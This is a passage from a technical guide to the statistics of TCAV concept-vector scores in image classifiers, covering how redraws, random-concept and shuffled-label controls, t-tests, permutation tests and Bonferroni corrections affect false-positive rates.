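| 20 | 100 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.8 |

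With the same network, concept and photographs, changing only how the analyst divides the photographs can move the expected score from 0.99 to 0.59, much closer to 0.5. Splitting can also increase the noise. Going from one run to five raises the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.16, because the large run almost always gives the right sign and the smaller ones often don't.

The last column matters most to a reader who only wants to know whether there is an effect. It rises at first and then levels off at about 1.8, because the distance from 0.5 and the noise shrink at the same rate. Twenty runs and a hundred runs therefore distinguish this effect from zero about equally well, but they differ in how well they estimate how often the concept raises the output. A reader who took 0.59 as that frequency would conclude that the concept hardly matters.

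The available experiments fit both positions. Wenkmann and Garreau measured the variance of the average, which would not reveal a shift in the average itself. In the bird experiment of Schnoor and colleagues, a single score from the full budget varied more than the average over five batches. By their formulas, this happens unless the full-budget run gets the sign right more than about 97 per cent of the time, so probably only a minority of the effects were clear-cut. Schnoor and colleagues prefer to fit one vector to all the data and replace the hard sign with a smooth function.

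Two multi-run scores are therefore comparable only if the runs used the same number of examples. The same effect can score 0.84 in a paper that uses 400 examples per run and 0.64 in one that uses 50. Papers should report the number of examples per run along with the number of runs.

In practice, analysts usually have enough random photographs. With a large image collection, they can give each of 30 runs its own 2,000 photographs and avoid the trade-off. Concept examples are scarcer, so splitting them does the most harm. Dividing 50 photographs of stripes among five runs, for example, would leave ten for each vector. It makes more sense to give every run a bootstrap sample of all 50.

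### Reading a plot of the redraws

The best plot is the simplest, with one dot per redraw on a scale from 0 to 1.

**A tight cluster** means that the score hardly depends on whatever the analyst redrew. If the cluster lies near 0.9, the concept vectors consistently raise the output for most of the class. A tight cluster near 0.5 is as ambiguous as a single score of 0.5. Even random vectors can produce such a cluster if the gradients within the class point in opposite directions.

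A broad spread means many signs change together from one redraw to the next. The concept may have no effect or only a weak one, and larger sets can help tell the two apart.

**Scores clustered at 0 and 1** are typical of affine heads, but with the released TCAV code some scores can fall in between. According to the PyTorch Concepts documentation, that code differentiates a loss based on the class probability instead of the logit. With three or more classes, the derivative therefore need not have the same sign for every input, even at an affine head.

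The mean and standard deviation are poor summaries of scores that fall into two clusters. The mean can fall in the empty gap between them, as it did for the necktie scores from Inception. When every score is 0 or 1, the standard deviation adds no information, because it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the mean, apart from a small correction for the number of runs. With 27 ones and 3 zeros, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the usual error bar would extend to 1.2, above the maximum possible score. It is shorter and more informative to report that 27 of 30 runs scored 1.

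Different patterns of scores can have the same mean and standard deviation. Five scores of 0, twenty of 0.5 and five of 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, just like scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Box plots, which the Captum tutorial uses, can also hide the pattern. For the necktie scores, the box would stretch from 0 to 1, which would look like a very broad spread and wouldn't show that the middle is empty.

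Plotting the sensitivity itself helps at an affine head, where it is a single number per run. Thirty sensitivities scattered closely around zero look very different from 27 large positive ones and 3 slightly negative ones.

Some published error bars show the standard deviation and others the standard error, so readers need to check which one is used. The standard deviation describes how far the score from a single redraw typically lies from the average. More redraws make its estimate more accurate but don't make it smaller. The standard error describes how far the average of $s$ redraws typically lies from the average of infinitely many. It is smaller because high and low scores partly cancel out when averaged, and it equals the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{s}$.

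The "striped" scores in Martin's experiment have a standard deviation of 0.28, which gives their average a standard error of 0.05 after 30 redraws and 0.01 after 500. More redraws don't reduce the spread between single runs. If half the runs scored near 0 and half near 1, 500 redraws would give an average of about 0.50 with a standard error of 0.02. That looks like solid proof that the concept is neutral, even though every run gave an extreme score.

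The standard error also covers only the variation from what the analyst redrew. For example, an analyst might use 50 random photographs as the concept set, with an affine head, difference-of-means vectors and a new reference set of 50 for each run. By Sheppard's formula, the standard error after 30 runs is typically about 0.07. But if the analyst repeated the 30 runs with other sets of 50 random photographs as the concept set, the average would vary around one half with a standard deviation of 0.30. After 500 runs, the standard error falls to 0.02, but the standard deviation between concept sets is still 0.29.

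## Building random-concept controls

When the same fifty random photographs serve as the concept set each time, their average score can be far from one half over any number of redraws. To judge a score for "striped", the analyst therefore needs scores from the same procedure for concepts that have no effect. Controls supply these scores, which together form the null distribution. Each control should go through every step that the real concept went through, from choosing images to averaging over redraws, and differ only in lacking the concept effect.

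Descriptions of the standard control differ. The paper by Kim and colleagues compares the scores with a fixed value of 0.5. After consulting the authors, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) note in *Best of both worlds* that the published code compares the scores with those of random concepts. The PyTorch Concepts documentation describes a comparison with vectors fitted to random labels. Each version tests a different null hypothesis, so a paper that reports "the TCAV significance test" should state which version it used.

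### Random sets against random sets

The simplest control replaces the concept set with random images. The analyst draws two sets from the same pool, calls one "concept" and the other "reference", fits a vector and computes the score. The null hypothesis is that the concept examples are another random draw from the pool. Nicolson and colleagues build their controls from pairs of random sets and use the average control score as the baseline for all other scores.

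In the usual procedure, the 30 vectors for "striped" share one concept set, while 30 random pairs can have many different ones. The "striped" scores may therefore agree with each other only because they share photographs. A closer control uses 50 random photographs as a fake concept, keeps them fixed through all 30 redraws of the reference set, and records the multi-run score. Each additional control needs 50 different photographs.

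At an affine head with difference-of-means vectors, one fake concept in ten averages below 0.05 or above 0.95 over many redraws with reference sets of 50, and six in ten do with reference sets of 500. By contrast, the average over 30 entirely fresh pairs typically lies within 0.09 of one half. An analyst who compared "striped" with fresh pairs could easily mistake a chance property of the 50 photographs for a concept effect.

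A hundred fake concepts with 30 redraws each require 3,000 vectors, which is still practical with stored activations.

### Why 45 pairs are not 45 controls

Pairing ten random sets gives 45 controls, but their scores depend on each other because each set appears in nine pairs.

This is clearest for the affine head with difference-of-means vectors, where a random set affects the scores only through one number, the dot product of its average activations with the class weights. A pair scores 1 if the set called "concept" has the larger number, and 0 otherwise. The ranking of the ten sets by this number therefore determines all 45 scores. For example, if set 1 ranks above set 2, and set 2 above set 3, the score for sets 1 and 3 adds no information.

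Swapping the two sets in a pair adds no information either, since it only turns a score of $T$ into $1 - T$ (if no sensitivity is zero). With both orders of every pair included, the 90 scores average exactly 0.5 for any network, so we can't use that average to test whether 0.5 is the right baseline.

The table gives the precision of the average control score at an affine head when the random sets are the same size. The figures follow from Sheppard's formula, because the sensitivities of two pairs that share a set have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5.

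| Scheme with ten random sets | Scores | Standard deviation of their average | Independent controls with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pairs without overlap | 5 | 0.22 | 5 |
| One set as the concept, against each of the other nine | 9 | 0.32 | 2.5 |
| All pairs, with the lower-numbered set as the concept | 45 | 0.12 | 16 |
| All pairs in both orders | 90 | 0 | none: the average is always 0.5 |

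Pairing one of ten random sets with each of the other nine is worse than forming five separate pairs, even though it produces more scores. Using all 45 possible pairs gives more information than the five separate pairs, but treating the 45 scores as independent will overstate the precision.

An analyst with a large image collection can avoid the problem by using separate image sets for each pair, since 45 pairs of 50-image sets need only 4,500 photographs. Where possible, the controls should also have their own reference sets, because sharing them with the concept vectors makes the two groups of scores correlated as well.

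### Shuffled labels

Pfau and colleagues keep the concept and reference images but shuffle the labels, so each group contains both kinds. They then fit a vector to the shuffled data. The null hypothesis is that the two kinds of image are interchangeable. This control matches the concept analysis in image source, set size and processing, and needs no extra images. Shuffling is also common for other linear classifiers on activations. For example, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses it to measure how well concept directions and classifier weights align by chance in language models.

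Schrouff and colleagues combine shuffling with the bootstrap. They draw 100 bootstrap samples of the data, and for each one they fit a vector with the true labels and ten with shuffled labels. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled vectors classify new examples at least as well as the true one, they conclude that the layer encodes the concept. They then use the same shuffled vectors to build a null distribution for the sensitivities.

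Shuffling doesn't remove the concept completely. With 50 striped and 50 random photographs, one group will typically end up with 27 or 28 striped ones instead of 25, so the vector will point slightly towards stripes or away from them. The rest of the vector is noise, which is also small, so stripes can account for much of the vector's direction. Larger sets don't help, because the leftover concept and the noise shrink at the same rate.

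Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured this leakage for steering, which adds a vector to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. Their vector was the average difference within 128 pairs of activations, and was meant to reduce Qwen3-14B's tendency to agree with the user. They compared it with three types of control. The first randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference, which amounts to shuffling the labels within pairs. The other two were random directions, one type drawn from the whole activation space and the other from the space spanned by the eight directions in which activations vary most. They drew 320 controls of each type and scaled all the vectors to change the model's output on neutral text by the same amount.

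| Control | Standard deviation of the cosine with the real vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 | Effect that 5% of controls exceed | Controls with a larger effect than the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, whole space | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random, eight main directions | 0.34 | 8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled within pairs | 0.58 | 25% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The real vector's effect of 4.23 passed the strict threshold against both kinds of random direction, but not against the shuffled vectors. The four shuffled vectors that had larger effects all had cosines above 0.8 with the real vector, so they were nearly copies of it.

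Luo and colleagues stress that leakage limits what the comparison can detect but doesn't invalidate it. For signed scores, leakage should make the control conservative. If the zebra output responds to stripes, shuffled vectors that point towards stripes will score high and those that point away will score low, which widens the null distribution and makes the real effect harder to detect. If the output doesn't respond to stripes, leakage has little influence on the scores. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of cosines between the controls and the real vector, which requires no further runs of the network.

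### Directions drawn at random

Another control uses no images and takes even less compute. The analyst draws a random number for each activation from a normal distribution and uses the resulting vector in place of the concept vector. The null hypothesis is that the real concept vector is no different from an arbitrary direction.

The weakness is that real concept vectors are far from arbitrary. A random vector in an eight-dimensional subspace has a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$ with any vector in that subspace. The measured 0.34 therefore implies that roughly nine tenths of the squared length of Luo and colleagues' steering vector lay within the subspace spanned by the eight main directions. A random direction in the whole space, which has about 5,000 dimensions, would have about 0.2 per cent of its squared length there.

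Recent studies of language models still use random directions as a control. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removes a concept direction from a model's activations and measures how much worse the activations then separate examples with and without the concept. Across 472 combinations of concept and model, removing the concept direction reduced the separation by 66 per cent on average, while removing random directions reduced it by only about $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. But geometry almost guarantees that random directions will have such a small effect, because a random direction has on average only $1/d$ of its squared length along any given direction. The comparison therefore shows little more than that removing an arbitrary direction would not have the same effect as removing the concept direction.

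*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report the position at which someone has added a concept vector to their activations. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was between 0 and 7 per cent in three models, far lower than with concept vectors. The size of the disturbance therefore can't explain the reports, but the result doesn't show that the models respond to concepts specifically, since a direction in which activations naturally vary might also have worked. The 60,000 trials for each random seed reused 200 directions, so they have the same kind of dependence as the pairs above.

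With signed scores, even a random vector nearly perpendicular to every gradient can score 0 or 1, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. Random directions are therefore not always easy to beat, but their scores can still have the wrong spread. In a class split evenly between the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) from the earlier example, a vector with equal noise in both coordinates scores 0 or 1 half the time. If the first coordinate has nine times the variance of the second, the vector does so 80 per cent of the time.

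### Why random images can be too weak

A classifier trained to separate a coherent concept, such as "striped", from random images may label 90 per cent of new photographs correctly, while one trained on two random sets from the same pool does no better than chance. Training accuracy does not show this difference, because in a layer with 131,072 activations a linear classifier can separate practically any two sets of 50 photographs perfectly.

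Vectors from random sets also vary more between redraws. With difference-of-means vectors, the average cosine between two redraws is about 0 when both random sets are redrawn, and about 0.5 when a fake concept keeps its 50 photographs and only the reference set is redrawn. A concept that is easy to separate from the reference set gives more similar vectors.

A concept that hardly matters can still get consistent scores if its vector is consistent across runs. At an affine head, a stable "striped" vector that is only slightly aligned with the class weights can score 1 in every run, while fresh random pairs score 0 about half the time. The concept then clearly differs from the control, although its effect may be negligible.

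Schrouff and colleagues found such a case in a small network they trained to distinguish vertical from horizontal bars. The bars were red or green, but the right answer did not depend on colour, and the network classified every test image correctly. Yet the colour concept was significant in two of three layers, although its sensitivities were smaller than those for orientation. The network still encoded colour, so the colour vectors were stable.

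### Unrelated concepts and unrelated classes

A stronger control is a coherent concept that should be irrelevant to the class. To test "striped" on zebras, the analyst could run other textures from the same collection through the full procedure. The null hypothesis is then that stripes affect the zebra output no more than a typical unrelated texture does. Each texture counts as one control, however many redraws it gets.

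It is hard to know which concepts are irrelevant to a class. "Banded" would be a poor control for zebras because bands look like stripes. Relevant concepts among the controls widen the null distribution and can hide a real effect. Artificial data reduces the guesswork. Schrouff and colleagues also used a dataset of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, and trained one network to recognise the objects and another to recognise the scenes. Concepts that define the classes of one network should be irrelevant to the other, so a concept tested on one network can serve as its own control on the other.

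A control can also keep the concept and change the class. Pfau and colleagues tested textures on great white sharks and colours on aprons. The concept vector stays the same, so its accuracy and stability do too. For stripes and zebras, the null hypothesis is that stripes affect the zebra output no more than they affect the output of the unrelated class.

Pfau and colleagues chose the first class in ImageNet's order that appeared unrelated, which limits the temptation to pick a convenient one. They acknowledge they don't know whether the network ignores texture in sharks. The gradients of shark pictures may also agree with each other either more or less than those of zebra pictures do, which would change the spread of the scores.

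This control works better with logits than with probabilities. The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so a step that raises the zebra probability of a shark picture lowers the probabilities of other classes, usually including "shark". The drop may be tiny, but the signed score counts it as much as a large one.

### Untrained networks

The analyst repeats the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, which has learned nothing about zebras or stripes. The null hypothesis is that training made no difference to the score.

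Pfau and colleagues mention this option but caution that concept classifiers are often less accurate in an untrained network, so a low rate of false alarms there may not carry over to a trained one. Random weights can also respond to stripes by accident, and a stable "striped" vector at an affine head would then score 1 in nearly every run. A single untrained network is therefore only one control, and a null distribution requires many sets of random weights.

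*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such comparisons throughout interpretability research. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which, under standard analysis, a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs of people. In a version of the language model BERT with random weights, a simple classifier could predict whether a film review was positive better than chance. The paper lists several milder alternatives, such as randomising only one block of the network, rotating the activations at random, or using partly trained versions, and notes that each answers a different question.

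Two of these ideas suit concept vectors particularly well. The first is to randomise only the part of the network after the chosen layer. This leaves the activations, the concept vectors and their accuracy unchanged, which avoids Pfau and colleagues' reservation, though the gradients may still behave differently from those of a trained network. The second is to apply the same random rotation to all 30 "striped" vectors, which keeps them as consistent with each other as before but points them in an arbitrary direction. This fixes the main weakness of random images, although the rotated vectors still don't reflect the shape of the activation distribution.

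### What to match

| Match | In practice | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Set size | If the concept uses 50 images against 500, so does the control | The control vectors are too noisy or too steady |
| Image source | Same collection, cropping, resolution and mix of classes | The score reflects the kind of picture |
| Classifier | Same type and settings | The same images give different vectors |
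| Layer and output | Same layer, class inputs, and choice of logit, probability or loss | The spread and even the signs can differ |
| Held-out accuracy | Similar accuracy on new examples | A stable vector competes with pure noise |
| Redraws | Same number, with the same ingredients changing | The averages have different spreads |

The source of the control images is the easiest thing to get wrong. ACE, an early method for finding concepts automatically, cuts patches out of images and enlarges them, but uses whole images as controls. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* criticises this because the test may then pick up the effect of the enlargement. Its own method crops and tiles the random images in the same way as the concept images. However, the concept patches still come from the class under study and the random ones from all other classes, so a concept may score high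 because it looks like the class.

A similar problem arises if the photographs of striped things include many zebras. When Pfau and colleagues take concept images from a labelled dataset, they use equal numbers from each class. They also use the other concepts, instead of random images, as the reference set for each concept, and a control for a vector built this way should do the same.

Controls built from random images are hard to match to real concepts on held-out accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues, for example, focus on concept vectors with at least 90 per cent accuracy on test data. Hardly any vector trained to separate two random sets of images would pass this filter, so applying it only to the real concepts gives them an advantage over the controls. The comparison is fairer if the controls are other coherent concepts that pass the same filter.

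### Measuring the average and the spread

Wenkmann and Garreau describe 0.5 as the value a random direction gets by chance, and Nicolson and colleagues report that the average they measured is often very close to 0.5. But measuring the average is safer than assuming it is 0.5, because the symmetry that assumption relies on can fail.

Zero gradients are one reason a random concept's average score can differ from 0.5, because they never count as positive. If a tenth of the zebra pictures have a zero gradient, a random concept averages 0.45. This can happen, for instance, when the units connecting the layer to the zebra output are inactive. In the variant by Pfau and colleagues, a change of exactly zero counts as positive, so the share would be 0.55 before they subtract one half. Schnoor and colleagues avoid the shift in their smooth version of the score by giving such inputs the neutral value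 0.5.

The average can also shift if the two random sets differ in size or come from different pools, because swapping them then changes the procedure. Small shifts are hard to measure. At an affine head, the average of 30 independent controls has a standard error of 0.09, so a value of 0.55 could easily be chance. Counting the inputs with a sensitivity of exactly zero is a more precise way to check for zero gradients.

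The spread of the controls' scores matters as much as their average. Suppose "striped" has a multi-run score of 0.8 and the controls average 0.5. If the controls' multi-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, "striped" is six standard deviations above their average. If the standard deviation is 0.3, "striped" is only one above, and many controls would score as high. At an affine head, no single-run score can stand out, because every control also scores 0 or 1.

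To miss fewer real effects, Pfau and colleagues suggest choosing the concept set whose shuffled vectors give the least variable scores. But shuffling the labels leaves some of the concept in these vectors, which makes their scores more variable if the class responds strongly to the concept. The rule may therefore discard the set that shows the effect best.

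## Choosing and computing the test

A significance test turns the gap between a concept's score and the no-effect value into a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the concept had no effect. Analysts usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05 or 0.01. Computing p requires an estimate of how much scores vary by chance. The common tests estimate this from the spread of scores across redraws, which is too small when every redraw uses the same concept photographs.

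### The t-test against one half

The original test of Kim and colleagues takes the scores from $s$ redraws and computes

$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{\mathrm{SD}/\sqrt{s}}$$

where $\bar T$ is the multi-run score and SD is the standard deviation of the individual scores. The null hypothesis is that the expected score is 0.5. *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023), which applies the method to a network that reads brain recordings, states it as half of the examples having positive sensitivity and the other half negative or zero.

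The test assumes that the scores are independent and that their average is roughly normal. If so, under the null hypothesis $t$ lies outside ±2.05 in 5 per cent of analyses with 30 redraws. With 500 redraws, the corresponding cutoff is ±1.96. Kim and colleagues add a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests $m$. They use $m = 2$, so $p$ must be below 0.025 instead of 0.05.

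The assumption that scores are normally distributed is the lesser worry. Even if every score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is about as far from normal as scores can get, the test at the 5 per cent level gives a false positive 4.3 per cent of the time with 30 independent redraws. If all 30 scores agree, the standard deviation is zero and $t$ is infinite, so some programs print a p-value of 0 and others print an error.

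Because the formula contains $\sqrt{s}$, an analyst can reach significance just by adding redraws, without any change in the concept or the network. With a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.3, 30 redraws give $t = 0.9$, which is far from significant, and 500 give $t = 3.7$, which is highly significant. About 140 redraws are enough to pass the 5 per cent threshold.

Any t-test will detect a tiny difference given enough data. This isn't a flaw in itself, but it becomes one if the difference comes from the particular photographs in the concept set rather than from the concept.

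### Tests against random-concept scores

Nicolson and colleagues compare the concept's scores with those of random concepts, using Welch's t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar T_C - \bar T_R}{\sqrt{a + b}}, \qquad a = \frac{\mathrm{SD}_C^2}{s_C}, \quad b = \frac{\mathrm{SD}_R^2}{s_R}$$

Here $C$ stands for the concept and $R$ for the random controls. The cut-off for $t$ depends on the degrees of freedom, which are $(a+b)^2 / \big(a^2/(s_C-1) + b^2/(s_R-1)\big)$. The null hypothesis is that both groups have the same expected score, which doesn't have to be 0.5, and their spreads may differ. Nicolson and colleagues use a threshold of 0.01 to reduce false discoveries.

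Rank tests do not require normally distributed scores. The Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, pairs every concept score with every control score and counts the pairs in which the concept score is higher, with ties counting one half. Under the null hypothesis that both groups come from the same distribution, the expected count is $s_C s_R / 2$. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares a single group with 0.5. It ranks the scores by their distance from 0.5 and adds up the ranks of the scores above 0.5.

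The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has the same null hypothesis as the Mann–Whitney test, but it uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so it can also detect a difference in spread. When all scores are 0 or 1, these tests only compare the share of ones, and they still require independent scores.

Permutation tests take the null distribution from the data instead of from a formula. Pfau and colleagues use their shuffled-label controls for this, and compute

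$$p = \frac{\#\{\text{shuffled vectors with } |S'| \ge |S|\}}{\text{number of shuffled vectors}}$$

where $S$ is the real concept's score minus 0.5 and $S'$ is the same quantity for a shuffled vector. They use 500 shuffles to test whether the labels are interchangeable. Each shuffle also changes which photographs make up the concept set, and the tests based on redraws lack this variation.

### When every redraw uses the same concept photographs

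We calculated an example to show how much this matters. It uses a layer with an affine head and a meaningless concept set of 50 random photographs, which stays the same for all 30 redraws. Each redraw uses a new reference set of 50 photographs from the same pool and a difference-of-means vector.

Each run then depends only on averages, as with pairs of random sets. It scores 1 if the concept photographs have a higher average zebra logit than the reference photographs, and 0 if their average is lower.

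Over 30 runs there are 31 sets of photographs, one concept set and 30 reference sets, each with an average logit. All 31 come from the same pool, so the concept set is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. The number of runs that score 1 is the number of reference sets ranked below the concept set, so every result from 0 to 30 has a probability of 1/31. With very many redraws, the multi-run score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This holds for any distribution of activations that rules out ties, including the normal distribution.

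The t-test at the 5 per cent level rejects the null hypothesis if at most 9 or at least 21 of the 30 runs score 1. That covers 20 of the 31 equally likely results, so a meaningless concept comes out significant 65 per cent of the time. With 500 redraws, the share rises to 458 of 501, or 91 per cent. The table also shows results for a stricter threshold and for Welch's test, assuming as many independent control scores as redraws.

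| Test | Threshold | False positives, 30 redraws | False positives, 500 redraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test against 0.5 | 5% | 65% | 91% |
| t-test against 0.5 | 1% | 58% | 89% |
| Welch's test | 5% | 53% | 88% |
| Welch's test | 1% | 41% | 84% |

Welch's test does slightly better with few redraws, but only because noise in the control scores makes it less sensitive. With the 500 runs and 0.025 threshold that Kim and colleagues describe, the t-test would give false positives 90 per cent of the time. The signed-rank test with 30 redraws rejects in exactly the same cases as the t-test, so dropping the assumption of normality doesn't help.

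Nicolson and colleagues avoid layers with an affine head, but the problem also exists at earlier layers. The concept set contributes a chance error that is the same in every run, while each reference set contributes a fresh one. Averaging over $s$ runs shrinks the second kind of error and leaves the first as it was, but $t$ divides only by an estimate of the second. If the score responds roughly linearly to these errors, the variance of $t$ is about

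$$1 + s\,\frac{n_R}{n_C}$$

instead of 1, where $n_C$ and $n_R$ are the sizes of the concept and reference sets. With sets of equal size, the false positive rate is about 71 per cent for 30 redraws and 93 per cent for 500.

Larger reference sets make the vector more precise but the test worse. At an affine head, reference sets ten times the size of the concept set raise the false-positive rate for 30 redraws from 65 to about 88 per cent. Drawing a bootstrap sample of the concept photographs for each run lowers the rate only to just over half, because all the samples come from the same 50 photographs.

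Wenkmann and Garreau treat the scores from different reference sets as independent, which is correct for a fixed concept set. The t-test is then a valid test of whether the expected score for these particular 50 photographs is 0.5. Practically no set of 50 photographs has an expected score of exactly 0.5, so with enough reference sets the test nearly always rejects. A rejection gives little evidence about the average score across other sets of photographs of the same concept.

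The t-test works as intended if each run has its own concept photographs as well as its own reference photographs. Schnoor and colleagues assume separate photographs for each run in their model of the multi-run score, in which the number of runs with a positive sign follows a binomial distribution. With 50 concept photographs per run, 30 runs would take 1,500 photographs of stripes.

### False positives in practice

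In an early measurement of the problem, Pfau and colleagues tested their two control combinations, colours for aprons and textures for great white sharks, at five layers spread evenly through the image classifier GoogLeNet. They counted every significant result as a false positive. With the t-test, the TCAV score was significant in every case for both combinations, even after a Bonferroni correction. With their own score and the permutation test, 5 per cent of the colour results and 13 per cent of the texture results were significant before the correction, and none were significant after it.

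Their score differs from TCAV in that it measures the change in class probability after a step of finite size. To separate the effect of the score from that of the test, they tried three tests with each score. These figures are for textures and sharks only, without the correction:

| Null distribution or test | False positives, TCAV score | False positives, Pfau and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
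| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Shuffled labels | 60% | 13% |

For both scores, the choice of test made a large difference. Pfau and colleagues explain that the scores of shuffled vectors aren't normally distributed and that the t-test underestimates their variance. The calculation above suggests that the underestimated variance matters more.

However, the evidence is thin. All the percentages in the table are multiples of one fifteenth, which fits 15 tests, with three textures at each of five layers. If so, 13 per cent is 2 of 15 tests, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 2 to 40 per cent even if the tests were independent, which they are not, because they share a network, a class and three sets of textures.

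The ground truth is also unknown. The network could well use texture to tell smooth skin from rippled water, in which case some of the 60 per cent would be correct detections.

In a later experiment with coloured bars by Schrouff and colleagues, the right answer did not depend on colour, but false positives for colour remained after a Bonferroni correction for layers and concepts.

*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* includes a classifier trained on randomly shuffled diagnoses, so it had no real link between skin features and melanoma to learn. Its largest TCAV effect was still 0.83 times the median for the real melanoma classifiers, and 0.89 times with Captum, both above the limit of 0.25 that the researchers had set in advance. Of the Captum scores, 95.8 per cent were exactly 0 or 1. The comparison uses only one shuffled classifier and measures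 effect size, not the false-positive rate, but it shows that large TCAV effects can appear even when the training labels are random.

By contrast, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) concluded that TCAV is less prone to false positives. It compared ordinary networks that predict bone age with networks trained to rely on a planted signal, such as a tag in the image. Its tests, including Kolmogorov–Smirnov, correctly found no reliance on the signal in the ordinary networks. But these tests compare one network with another, so they don't directly estimate the false positive rate for a single concept in a single network.

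### Treating the concept set as one observation

The remedy is to count each concept set as one observation, however many redraws it gets. The test then has three steps:

1. Compute the multi-run score $T$ of the real concept, with its usual number of redraws.
2. Draw $B$ random concept sets of the same size. Keep each one fixed through the same number of redraws, and compute its multi-run score $T_b$.
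3. Count the random concepts whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real one, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : |T_b - 0.5| \ge |T - 0.5|\}}{B + 1}$$

The null hypothesis is that the concept set is another random draw from the pool. If so, the real concept is equally likely to have any rank among the $B + 1$ scores, and the probability that p is 0.05 or less is at most 5 per cent. The test doesn't assume normality or independent redraws. Extra redraws make both the real score and the control scores more precise, so adding redraws no longer produces significance by itself.

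The 1 in the numerator counts the real concept as one of the $B + 1$ sets. Without it, as in the formula of Pfau and colleagues, p is 0 if no control reaches the real score. With 500 shuffles, the difference between 0 and 1/501 is small, but it matters because a p-value of 0 passes every correction for multiple testing, however many tests there are.

Suppose "striped" has a multi-run score of 0.81 for zebras, and the analyst runs 99 random concepts. Two of them score at least 0.81 or at most 0.19. Then $p = (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03$, which is significant at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level.

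Suppose that at an affine head, 28 of 30 runs score 1, which gives a multi-run score of 0.93. The t-test gives $t = 9.4$ and a p-value below one in a billion. But with reference sets the same size as the concept set, 6 of the 31 equally likely results for a random concept are at least this extreme. On average, about 19 of the 99 controls would therefore be at least as extreme as the real concept, and p would be about 0.20.

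A few details matter in practice:

- **Centre.** If 0.5 isn't a plausible average, for instance because of zero gradients, the average of all $B + 1$ scores can replace it. Leaving the real concept out of this average would slightly favour a significant result.
- **Reference sets.** Either all concept sets, real and random, use the same 30 reference sets, or each has its own. Both options treat the real concept like the controls, which is all that a test based on ranks needs.

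- **Stopping early.** With 99 controls and a threshold of 5 per cent, the analyst can stop as soon as five controls match or beat the real score, because p can then no longer fall below 0.06. Pfau and colleagues use a similar rule, and report that their test was on average four times as fast as the original TCAV procedure.

The p-value is an estimate. If 5 per cent of all possible random concepts would match the real score, a p-value computed from 99 controls has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so repeating the analysis with new controls could easily give 0.03 or 0.07. With 999 controls, the standard deviation falls to 0.007.

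The same formula works with other textures as controls, but 40 textures can't give a p-value below 1/41, or 0.024.

For an affine head, the difference-of-means score only compares average logits, so the analyst can skip the concept vectors and use Welch's test to compare the zebra logits of the 50 striped photographs with those of a few thousand random ones. Each photograph is then one observation, which gives the independence the test requires. The computation takes a single pass through the network.

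### Many concepts, classes and layers

When there is no real effect, a single test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one false positive in $m$ independent tests is $1 - 0.95^m$. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives this chance as over 64 per cent for 20 tests and over 99 per cent for 100.

A concept analysis can easily involve many tests. Several of the GoogLeNet charts of Kim and colleagues show three concepts at ten layers, which makes 30 tests. A correction with $m = 2$ is too weak for that many, because at a threshold of 0.025, 30 independent tests have a 53 per cent chance of at least one false positive. The number $m$ should include every combination of concept, class and layer that the analyst tried, including those left out of the final chart.

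The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive among all the tests. It works whether or not the tests are independent, which is useful here because scores at neighbouring layers tend to be correlated.

With random concepts as controls, the correction also determines how many the analyst needs. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, and it has to be no larger than $\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the overall level. This requires

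$$B \ge \frac{m}{\alpha} - 1$$

For 50 tests at an overall level of 5 per cent, each p-value must be 0.001 or less, so the analyst needs at least 999 random concepts. With 999, a concept passes only if none of them matches its score. Pfau and colleagues note the same constraint for shuffled labels: the number of shuffles must grow in proportion to the number of layers. Because each layer also needs its own run, the worst-case computing time grows with the square of the number of layers.

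The tests can share controls. All concepts with the same set size can use the same 999 random concepts at a given layer, and their vectors can be reused for every class. This makes the p-values dependent, but the Bonferroni correction is still valid. The random sets need about 50,000 photographs, which is fewer than large collections such as ImageNet contain.

Testing all layers together also reduces the number of controls needed. The analyst first puts the scores on a common scale, for example each set's rank among all $B + 1$ sets at that layer. Otherwise the layers near the output, where random scores spread most widely, would dominate. For each concept set, real or random, the analyst then takes the most extreme result across all layers and uses it in the formula for p. Because this is one test, 99 controls are enough for a single concept and class.

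By contrast, averaging only the significant layers exaggerates effects. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) tested a "dog" concept at several layers of ResNet-50 with a t-test at 0.01, and reported the average score of the layers that passed. In the affine-head example with 30 redraws, the multi-run score of a meaningless concept is on average 0.26 away from one half, but this distance rises to 0.35 among the results that pass the t-test at 5 per cent.

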